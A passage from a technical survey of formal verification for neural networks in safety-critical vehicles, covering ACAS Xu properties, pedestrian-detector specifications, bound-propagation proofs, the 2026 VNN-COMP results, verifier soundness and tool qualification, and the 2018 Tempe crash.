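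Two other properties failed, for different reasons. Under property 8, if vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or give "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which one network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks concerned, 35 violated it, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was therefore wrong, but an assessor should be wary of such a conclusion, since a developer could excuse a real fault in the same way.

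Ten properties leave most encounters unspecified, but here the lookup table can serve as a complete specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used the table this way for two simplified collision avoidance systems. They compared networks with the table at every grid point and stored the table's advice wherever a network differed. The best designs matched at least 97% of the table before correction, and the networks combined with the stored advice match all of it. This comparison does not cover inputs between grid points, although an earlier study had checked whole regions for a single pair of speeds. A perfect match also reproduces any mistakes in the table, so someone still has to show that the table's advice is safe. Hobbs, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, helped write ten further properties, but these concern the flight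 that results from the advice and belong with proofs about the whole control loop.

### Every image that contains a pedestrian

For the pedestrian detector, the obvious precondition is "the image contains a pedestrian" and the postcondition is "the score is at least 0.500". The postcondition is already mathematical, but the precondition has to be restated in terms of pixel values.

Verifiers usually work with sets of a simple shape, such as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Suppose one image shows a pedestrian in a light coat (brightness 200 out of 255) on a dark road (50), and another shows the same outline with a dark coat (50) on a light road (200). Limits that admit both images must allow each of these pixels any value from 50 to 200, so they also admit an image in which every pixel is 125, a blank grey rectangle. Many smaller sets would avoid this problem, but there are far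 too many images to cover that way. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$ such images. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that all of these are technically images, but that few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones.

A pedestrian is hard to define precisely in words. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* considers the rule that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. This rule misses a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a sign. It also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". A formula that selected exactly the right images would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the manufacturer could install it instead of the network. As *Towards Reliable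 Neural Specifications* (2022) puts it, writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution".

Sometimes there is no right answer to specify. Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, point out that people too can find an airport scene ambiguous in bad weather. They consider a complete formal specification of perception "almost impossible". Developers instead use labelled images, which give the right answer only for those images.

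### Local robustness as a substitute

Local robustness extends each example to its immediate surroundings. A network is locally robust at an input $x$, within a distance $\delta$, if

$$\forall x':\ \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \Rightarrow \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

Here $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input. For an image with $\delta = 8$, each pixel may independently become up to 8 levels brighter or darker, and the network's decision must stay the same. The images within this distance form a "ball" around $x$. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), much of the research uses such properties because nobody has to describe a set of meaningful images.

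Local robustness is useful against small disturbances, such as sensor noise or an attacker's slight changes to pixels. Unlike a test, a proof covers every combination of changes in the ball. But local robustness is a poor substitute for the requirement that the network detect pedestrians, as three cases show.

Suppose the network gives a score of 0.1 to an image with a pedestrian in plain view, and no image in the ball scores above 0.2. The network is dangerously wrong but still locally robust at that image, because the formula compares the network's labels only with each other, not with the correct label. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" is robust at every image and every distance. Engineers can fix this by having a person label the central image and requiring the network to give that label throughout the ball.

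Rain or a turned head is harder to handle, because it changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels. Even shifting the whole image by one pixel can move it outside the ball. If a dark coat has brightness 40 and the road behind it 180, a pixel at the edge of the coat changes by 140. A driver would not notice the difference, but the proof does not cover it. Increasing $\delta$ to 140 would not solve this, because the ball would then include images with no recognisable pedestrian.

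But some small changes should change the answer. At dusk, a distant pedestrian in grey may differ from the road by only 6 levels. The ball of radius 8 around that image includes the same road with nobody on it, so a network that is robust there must get one of the two images wrong. ACAS Xu has the same problem, because the correct advice must change somewhere between "clear of conflict" and "strong left". *Reluplex* tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. Three were robust at a distance of 0.1, the largest it tried, while the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. A short safe distance might mean that the network is fragile, or that the input is close to a point where the answer should change. Engineers can look up the correct advice for ACAS Xu in the table, but they have to judge the correct answer for images themselves.

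### Describing realistic changes

A specification can cover larger changes by describing how they arise. Let $T_p(x)$ be the image $x$ after a change with a few adjustable settings $p$. The network must still label $T_p(x)$ correctly for all $p$ in a stated range. For lighting, $T$ could multiply every pixel by a contrast factor and add a brightness offset. These two numbers control three million pixel values, so the specification can easily include a uniform change of 40 levels, which is well outside the ball of radius 8. Rotation, shifts, fog and snow can be described similarly, though the formulas for weather are more complicated and less exact.

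A requirement that small changes to an image leave the network's answer the same must also limit the total change. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* gives the example that moving an image's content one pixel to the right should never change a pedestrian classifier's answer. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer could meet this requirement for all images, because if black pixels fill the gap on the left, enough one-pixel moves turn any image completely black. A usable specification limits the shift and starts from images in which the pedestrian remains visible. Snow needs a similar limit, because enough of it hides the pedestrian.

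An image generator can go further and replace the starting images. In *CAMUS*, the specification covers the simulator as well as the network. If $g$ turns a scene description $s$ into an image, the property becomes

$$\forall s:\ \text{pre}(s) \Rightarrow \text{post}(s, F(g(s)))$$

The precondition can now describe the scene, such as an adult crossing 10 to 20 metres ahead at one to three metres per second. That range includes 2.5 metres per second, a speed that SMIRK's tests skipped. But the verifier needs a mathematical description of the simulator, which *CAMUS* leaves for later work. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a neural network as the image generator, so a verifier can analyse it together with the perception network. Each range of scene settings then covers infinitely many images, and if the proof fails, the generator can usually produce an image that the perception network gets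 wrong. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never draws a person in a wheelchair, or draws rain unconvincingly, the proof gives an assessor little evidence about how the perception network handles those conditions on a real road.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes specification networks, networks trained to serve as the definition of a concept such as "pedestrian". The property to verify might be that the detector recognises a pedestrian whenever the specification network does. Regulators or test bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply the specification networks, which could make sense if these are accurate but too large to run in a car. The specification network's mistakes would also become part of the specification, so someone would have to certify that network by other means.

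*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* instead defines the set of inputs by the pattern of active and inactive units in the network that is typical of a class. This set can extend well beyond the ball around any one image. However, the pattern comes from the network under examination and its training data, so if the network has learned to associate pedestrians with pavements, the pattern may reflect that.

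### Comparing networks, and a language for properties

Some useful properties compare two networks, so engineers can state them without defining a pedestrian. If $F$ is the trained detector and $G$ the deployed one, engineers can require that $|F(x) - G(x)| \le 0.002$ for every image $x$ in a stated set. In the earlier example, the trained network always scored at least 0.503, so this requirement would keep the deployed score above the braking threshold of 0.500. The requirement can still hold when both networks are wrong.

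The two networks can also be copies of the same network. *Reluplex* defines global robustness by giving one input to each copy and requiring that close inputs produce close outputs, wherever the inputs lie. This removes the need to choose a central image but doubles the number of units in the proof. The verifier could prove the property only for small networks.

Engineers must state such properties precisely for a verifier. The most common language for this is VNN-LIB, which many verifiers support and which is used in an annual competition. A VNN-LIB file usually states the opposite of the desired property, and the verifier checks whether any input satisfies it. If none does, the property holds. Version 1.0 could easily express property 3 as limits on five inputs and a comparison of outputs. But it assumed one network with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, users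 had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified differed from the ones they would deploy.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A file can now name several networks and declare that two of them are identical, or that they share a structure but have different weights, as after retraining or quantisation. This helps a verifier reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Users can also refer to a network's internal values, which they need to do to describe patterns of active units, and to several inputs, such as a camera image and radar data.

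Version 2.0 also requires a number type for each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point, and gives each file an exact mathematical meaning. Version 1.0 did neither, so two verifiers could interpret the same file differently. Version 2.0 does not convert between number types, so engineers cannot directly compare a 32-bit score from one network with an 8-bit score from another. They have to give both networks the same output type. The new version also does not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

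### A requirement nobody wrote: Tempe, 2018

A specification can also fail by omitting a situation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had computed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
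|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also had no function for anticipating that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. By the time it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her. It then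 suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators reported meeting them occasionally. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The missing requirement therefore concerned a familiar situation, but a proof that the software met its existing requirements would not have revealed the omission. The crash also had other causes. The operator was watching a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

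One requirement that could have helped is that the software shall keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. This requirement can be written without defining a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep these positions and to account for the possibility of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

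### What partial specifications can catch

The rule about previous positions is a partial specification, which constrains the software without fully defining its behaviour. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* argues for writing the strongest partial specification possible and adding requirements for the training and test data. Developers can use the partial specification to select data, guide training, verify the finished network and check outputs in operation. These uses are a good reply to the objection that formal methods are useless without a definition of a pedestrian. Property 8, for example, covered only a small part of what ACAS Xu does but still exposed a real error.

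However, finding errors is easier than showing that none remain. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* gives another partial rule, that anything 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian. A detector that breaks this rule probably has a fault, but one that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. Requiring robustness to small changes as well doesn't help, because that detector is also robust. Only rules that require it to detect someone, such as matching the correct labels on real images or generated scenes, can exclude it, and they cover only the people and conditions that somebody thought to include.

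The proposed adaptation of ISO 26262 therefore requires the partial specification and the data together to cover the software's input domain adequately. For ACAS Xu, engineers can calculate which distances, angles and speeds the properties cover. For camera images, they can count the scenes, postures and weather conditions on their own list, but they cannot calculate what share of real streets that list represents.

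## Proving a property of a network

The second claim is that the trained network meets its specification. Proving this usually means showing that a minimum or maximum stays within a limit. For the pedestrian detector, the lowest score over a stated set of images must be above 0.500. No verifier can try every image, so verifiers calculate bounds that hold for the whole set. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how.

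### A proof by hand

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the network compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is above 0 for every allowed input. Testing the four corners gives 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, all above 0, but leaves infinitely many inputs untested.

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. Therefore, $y$ is at least $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$.

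The bound of −0.5 is correct but too low to prove the property. It combines two worst cases that cannot occur together, because the first unit outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, while the second outputs 1 only if $x_1$ is 1. A verifier that relies on this bound is sound, because it never declares a false property proved, but it is incomplete, because it cannot prove or disprove every property. Here it returns "unknown", and the negative bound is not evidence that the property fails.

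A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. The first unit's sum is never negative, so its output is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. The second unit is undecided: its sum $z = x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign, so the ReLU sometimes passes it on and sometimes outputs zero. The verifier replaces this bent function with a straight line that lies on or above it. For a sum between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the tightest such line is

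$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this is $(z+1)/2$. Since $y$ subtracts the second unit, an upper bound on the unit gives a lower bound on $y$:

$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + 0.5 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$$

The right-hand side is never below 0, so $y$ is at least 0. This bound is much tighter than −0.5, but it does not prove the property, which requires $y$ to be above 0. Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, in which a verifier carries bounds through the network layer by layer.

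The remaining error comes from the straight line, so the next step removes the line by treating the cases $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 < 0$ separately.

- If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, the second unit outputs $x_1 - x_2$, so $y = 2x_2 + 0.5$.
- If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, the second unit outputs 0, so $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$.

In both cases $y$ is at least 0.5. The cases cover every input, so this is a proof. The network's margin is therefore 0.5, because $y$ equals 0.5 whenever $x_2$ is 0.

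Branch and bound combines bounds with case splits. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input set. If that bound does not prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits on its sign and bounds each case again. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others further. Once a case has no undecided units, the network is a linear formula there, and the verifier can calculate its exact minimum. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.5, the first case would reach −0.1 at the input (0.7, 0), and the verifier would return that input as a counterexample. For ReLU networks, this procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample, given enough time, so it is complete as well as sound.

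### Why the cases multiply

Each split can double the number of cases, so fifty undecided units can produce up to about $10^{15}$ cases. The number is usually far smaller, because splitting on one unit often decides others, and the verifier settles many cases long before it has split on every unit.

No known method avoids this growth for all networks. *Reluplex* proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others.

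In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks that each encode a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Further units check that every input is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input passes these checks and keeps all the condition units at 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known program can do.

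This is a statement about the worst case. The test set contained 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them. A developer cannot tell from the theory whether a proof for a particular network will finish in a practical amount of time, and has to run a verifier to find out.

### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

*Reluplex* extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with linear constraints. It treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allowed their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repaired the violations one by one, and split a ReLU into cases only if repairs kept failing. This avoided most splits, but the linear problems were slow to solve and hard to parallelize.

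Later verifiers emphasized fast bounds over exact solving. CROWN, published in 2018, propagates straight-line bounds like the one in the worked example through networks with many layers. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly, so a verifier can bound thousands of cases at once. CROWN's successor, alpha-beta-CROWN, was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois and is named for the two refinements it adds.

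When a formula adds an undecided unit instead of subtracting it, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, but the slope affects how tight the resulting bound is. For $\text{ReLU}(z) - 0.5z$ with $z$ between −1 and 1, setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, whereas 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose "alpha" refers to these slopes, adjusts them throughout the network by gradient ascent, much as a training program adjusts weights.

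Beta is a multiplier that lets the verifier use the constraint added by a split. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ in the case $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. Over the whole square the minimum is −0.5, at the point (0, 1), but that point does not belong to this case. Subtracting $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is never negative here, cannot raise the expression, and it leaves $0.5x_1$, so the bound is 0. Beta is 0.5 in this example, and in general the verifier searches for the best value. This gives most of the benefit of a linear solver without running one.

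The team has since added cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude impossible combinations of units, and extended the case splits to functions other than ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's description of a further step, which discards the parts of a case already proved. This cut the running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

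Other verifiers describe sets of values with geometric shapes instead of pairs of lines. Zonotopes are symmetrical shapes that record which values vary together, and star sets do the same with more general linear constraints. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive units cannot produce a counterexample, it records the combination and avoids it from then on.

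Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have become faster. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 problems on these networks, and three verifiers solved them all. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The participants propose sets of instances, called benchmarks, and vote on which to include in the main track. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The organisers run all the verifiers themselves, on rented computers of equal cost. They presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July.

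A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, and nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportionate share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

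| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several, with branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning | 1,725.5 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 59% | 0 |
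| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 53% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 61% | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets | 984.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 46% | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | Branch and bound | 650.3 | 46% | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 41% | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling | 450.8 | 17% | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | Intervals, branch and bound | 0 | 8% | 955 |

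Some tools did not attempt every benchmark, which lowers their share. Solved instances include those refuted by a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Nearly a third of all instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, whose networks had only about 4,000 weights. Without that benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 91% rather than 94%. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 199 concerned the local robustness of image classifiers.

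SuperSimple's results show how much branch and bound contributes. Its developer built it as a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

Penalties changed the ranking. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, lost all its points on two benchmarks because of 94 penalised answers. Without those penalties it would have come third. The count of penalised answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the number of unsound results is lower. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes the tool's invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty was on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers.

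In a second track of six less popular benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 245 instances and took the full 600 points.

The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in its main track. Alpha-beta-CROWN also won that year, solving about 95% of the instances. The slightly lower share in 2026 does not mean that verifiers got worse, because the main track added seven benchmarks from the previous year's second track and a new one chosen for its difficulty. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, the winner's share rose from 65% to 80%. Smaller changes mean little because the instances were not identical in the two years.

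The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two people at Stony Brook University made in two months. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the code. Vibecheck finished within 3% of a tool that several universities had developed for years, and none of its answers were penalised.

### Large networks and small properties

The largest network in the main track was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), about twenty times as many as the pedestrian detector. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, most in well under a minute. But it settled only 62% of the questions about two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

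Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many units the input set leaves undecided and how loose the bounds become through the network. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only a single pixel change. For the transformers, every input value could change by up to 1/255 of its range, and the benchmark excluded questions that simple bounds could answer.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
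|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties of its advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity and output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after small changes to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same sign after small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
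| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A Collins Aerospace network estimates how long an aircraft component will last. One of the properties to be checked is monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs change. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about the network. An engineer can expect such tools to determine whether a small network meets requirements like these.

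The results are worse for the traffic sign networks, whose task is closer to driving. Their weights are almost all either +1 or −1, which suits small computers, and the best of them classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Another benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. The property to prove is that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object after small changes to the image. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 instances. This is the competition's closest result to a proof about a pedestrian detector, but the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels.

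The image generator in the table follows the approach of *Generate and Verify*, described earlier. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier therefore has only five inputs to cover. Most of the instances were false.

Recent driving models are much larger than any of these networks. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, some 70 times as many as VGGNet-16. In April 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng announced that it was developing a model with 72 billion. Both companies intend these models to be used for training smaller ones that run in the car, so the networks on board may be closer in size to what verifiers can handle. Even so, a proof that one image keeps its label when its pixels change slightly covers very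 little of what a driving model does.

### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also train the network so that it is easier to verify. In the worked example, suppose training had added a bias of −1 to the second unit. Its sum, $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, would never be positive, so the unit would always output 0. Interval arithmetic alone would then prove that $y$ is at least 0.5. But with that unit inactive, the network could represent fewer functions.

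Certified training adjusts a network's weights to improve its worst-case scores. For each training image, the program computes intervals that contain the scores of all images within a chosen distance. The worst case combines the lowest score in the right class's interval with the highest scores in the other classes' intervals. Used alone, this method constrains the network too much because the intervals are so loose. Recent methods therefore combine it with training on the most harmful altered images that a search can find.

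Certified accuracy measures the result as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no image within the given distance of the original is classified differently. For the benchmark on certified training, Kaulen trained six networks with a recent method and gave the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
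|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images in ten classes, and ordinary training reaches more than 95% accuracy on it. At a distance of 8/255, the 8 brightness levels in the earlier example, accuracy falls below 58%, and the verifier can certify only about a third of the images. At 2 levels, accuracy falls by about ten percentage points.

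The wide network at 2/255 may be more robust than its certified accuracy suggests. If every unresolved image were robust, its figure would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Which of the two looks better depends on the verifier's time limit.

A pedestrian detector has only two classes and might lose less accuracy, but a manufacturer would have to measure the loss. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss 7% of nearby pedestrians, so losing even a few points could use up the whole allowance. For most cameras, a guarantee about slight changes in brightness doesn't seem worth missing more pedestrians on ordinary days. This trade-off rarely arises for networks with few inputs. Verifiers settled the ACAS Xu properties, for example, on networks that had no special training.

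### Whether an authority can trust the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier concludes that no input violates the property, it usually outputs only "unsat", and users cannot tell from that output whether a bug in the verifier has made the answer wrong.

The competition's organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. In 2025, NNV reported that 190 of 200 robustness properties of the 100-class image classifiers held, and got the top score on that benchmark. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results, allowing for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, 19 of those answers counted as wrong. In 2026, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The transformer benchmark contains almost no properties with known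 counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also do well on it. ACT may have a better method, but it solved only a quarter of the 100-class classifier benchmark.

Some tools are not designed to produce proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the 2026 competition credited it with 204 of them. NNV and n2v have a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An authority would therefore need to know both the tool and the method that produced a result.

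Researchers have begun to test verifiers as they would any other program. One technique is to run them on the logic puzzles described above, which have known answers. Another is to use SoundnessBench, the benchmark on which alpha-beta-CROWN had its one penalty, whose networks have deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A third is to compare a verifier's bounds with real runs of the network. If a verifier put the second unit of the worked example at no more than 0.8, the input (1, 0) would expose the bug, because the unit then outputs 1. ACT checks its own bounds this way.

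Using two verifiers helps only if they are independent. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the same library as alpha-beta-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both. Tests and agreement between verifiers can make a bug less likely, but they cannot show that a particular proof is right.

A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the worked example, it would list the two cases and the formula for $y$ in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input, that the formulas follow from the weights, and that neither formula can give a value below 0.5. It would not need information about how the verifier chose the split, and no bug in the verifier could make the checker accept a false proof. Research on such certificates for neural networks goes back to at least 2022, and Ladner and colleagues describe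 requiring them as a longer-term goal of the competition. The main obstacle is size, since a proof with a million cases needs a certificate that covers all of them.

Checking everything inside a proof assistant such as Lean, which has a small core that mathematicians already trust, would be better still. Daggitt (2026), who helped write VNN-LIB 2.0, explains why the obvious approach fails. Just writing the network down may crash the proof assistant, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. PyTorch, which many developers use to build their networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each one that a network uses would need an exact definition.

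Aviation's existing software standard, DO-178C, requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. Its companion, DO-330, defines five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The strictest levels are for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. If developers use its proofs to justify skipping other checks, it needs TQL-4 for software at DAL A or B. At DAL C, the highest level the draft standard for machine learning allows, it still needs only TQL-5.

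At TQL-5, developers state what the tool has to do in their project and show by testing that it does so. They don't need evidence of how its makers designed it. This is feasible for a neural network verifier, but the tests would have to include hidden counterexamples like those in SoundnessBench, since easy cases would not reveal an unsound bound. At TQL-4, developers need more detailed requirements for the tool and evidence that it meets them. That would be harder for alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines research code for graphics processors with Gurobi, a commercial solver that it needs for some benchmarks.

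Certificates offer a way around this. If a checker confirms every proof, the verifier's output has been checked, so only the checker needs qualification. ISO 26262 has a similar effect for cars, because it requires less confidence in a tool when other measures are likely to catch its errors. The verifier could then be as complicated as its developers like, and either people or an AI could write it.

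Qualifying even a mature verifier of ordinary software takes work. ESBMC, which checks programs in C and other languages, dates from 2009 and has won 43 competition awards. The survey *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), co-written by the tool's founding developer, still lists compliance with safety standards among the tool's open challenges.

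## Proving that the whole control loop is safe

The third claim is that the machine containing the network is safe. This does not follow from the second. Suppose engineers prove that the pedestrian detector recognises every pedestrian within 20 metres. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 12 metres to stop. On a wet road it may manage only half that deceleration. It would then need 24 metres, so it would hit a pedestrian whom the network first recognised at 20 metres.

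A network can also break its specification without causing harm. If the detector misses the pedestrian in three frames in a row on the dry road, the car travels another 1.4 metres before braking and still stops more than 6 metres short of them.

### Near-collisions with ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the networks also keep the two aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They defined a near-collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

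They worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, then ran the networks to see from which of those positions the advice would have led to the near-collision. They repeated this until they ran out of positions or got back to a starting point more than 10 nautical miles away. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They replayed the failures on the original system, without rounding.

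Near-collisions usually turned up within a minute. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks turn the aircraft back. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's direction jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These two values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

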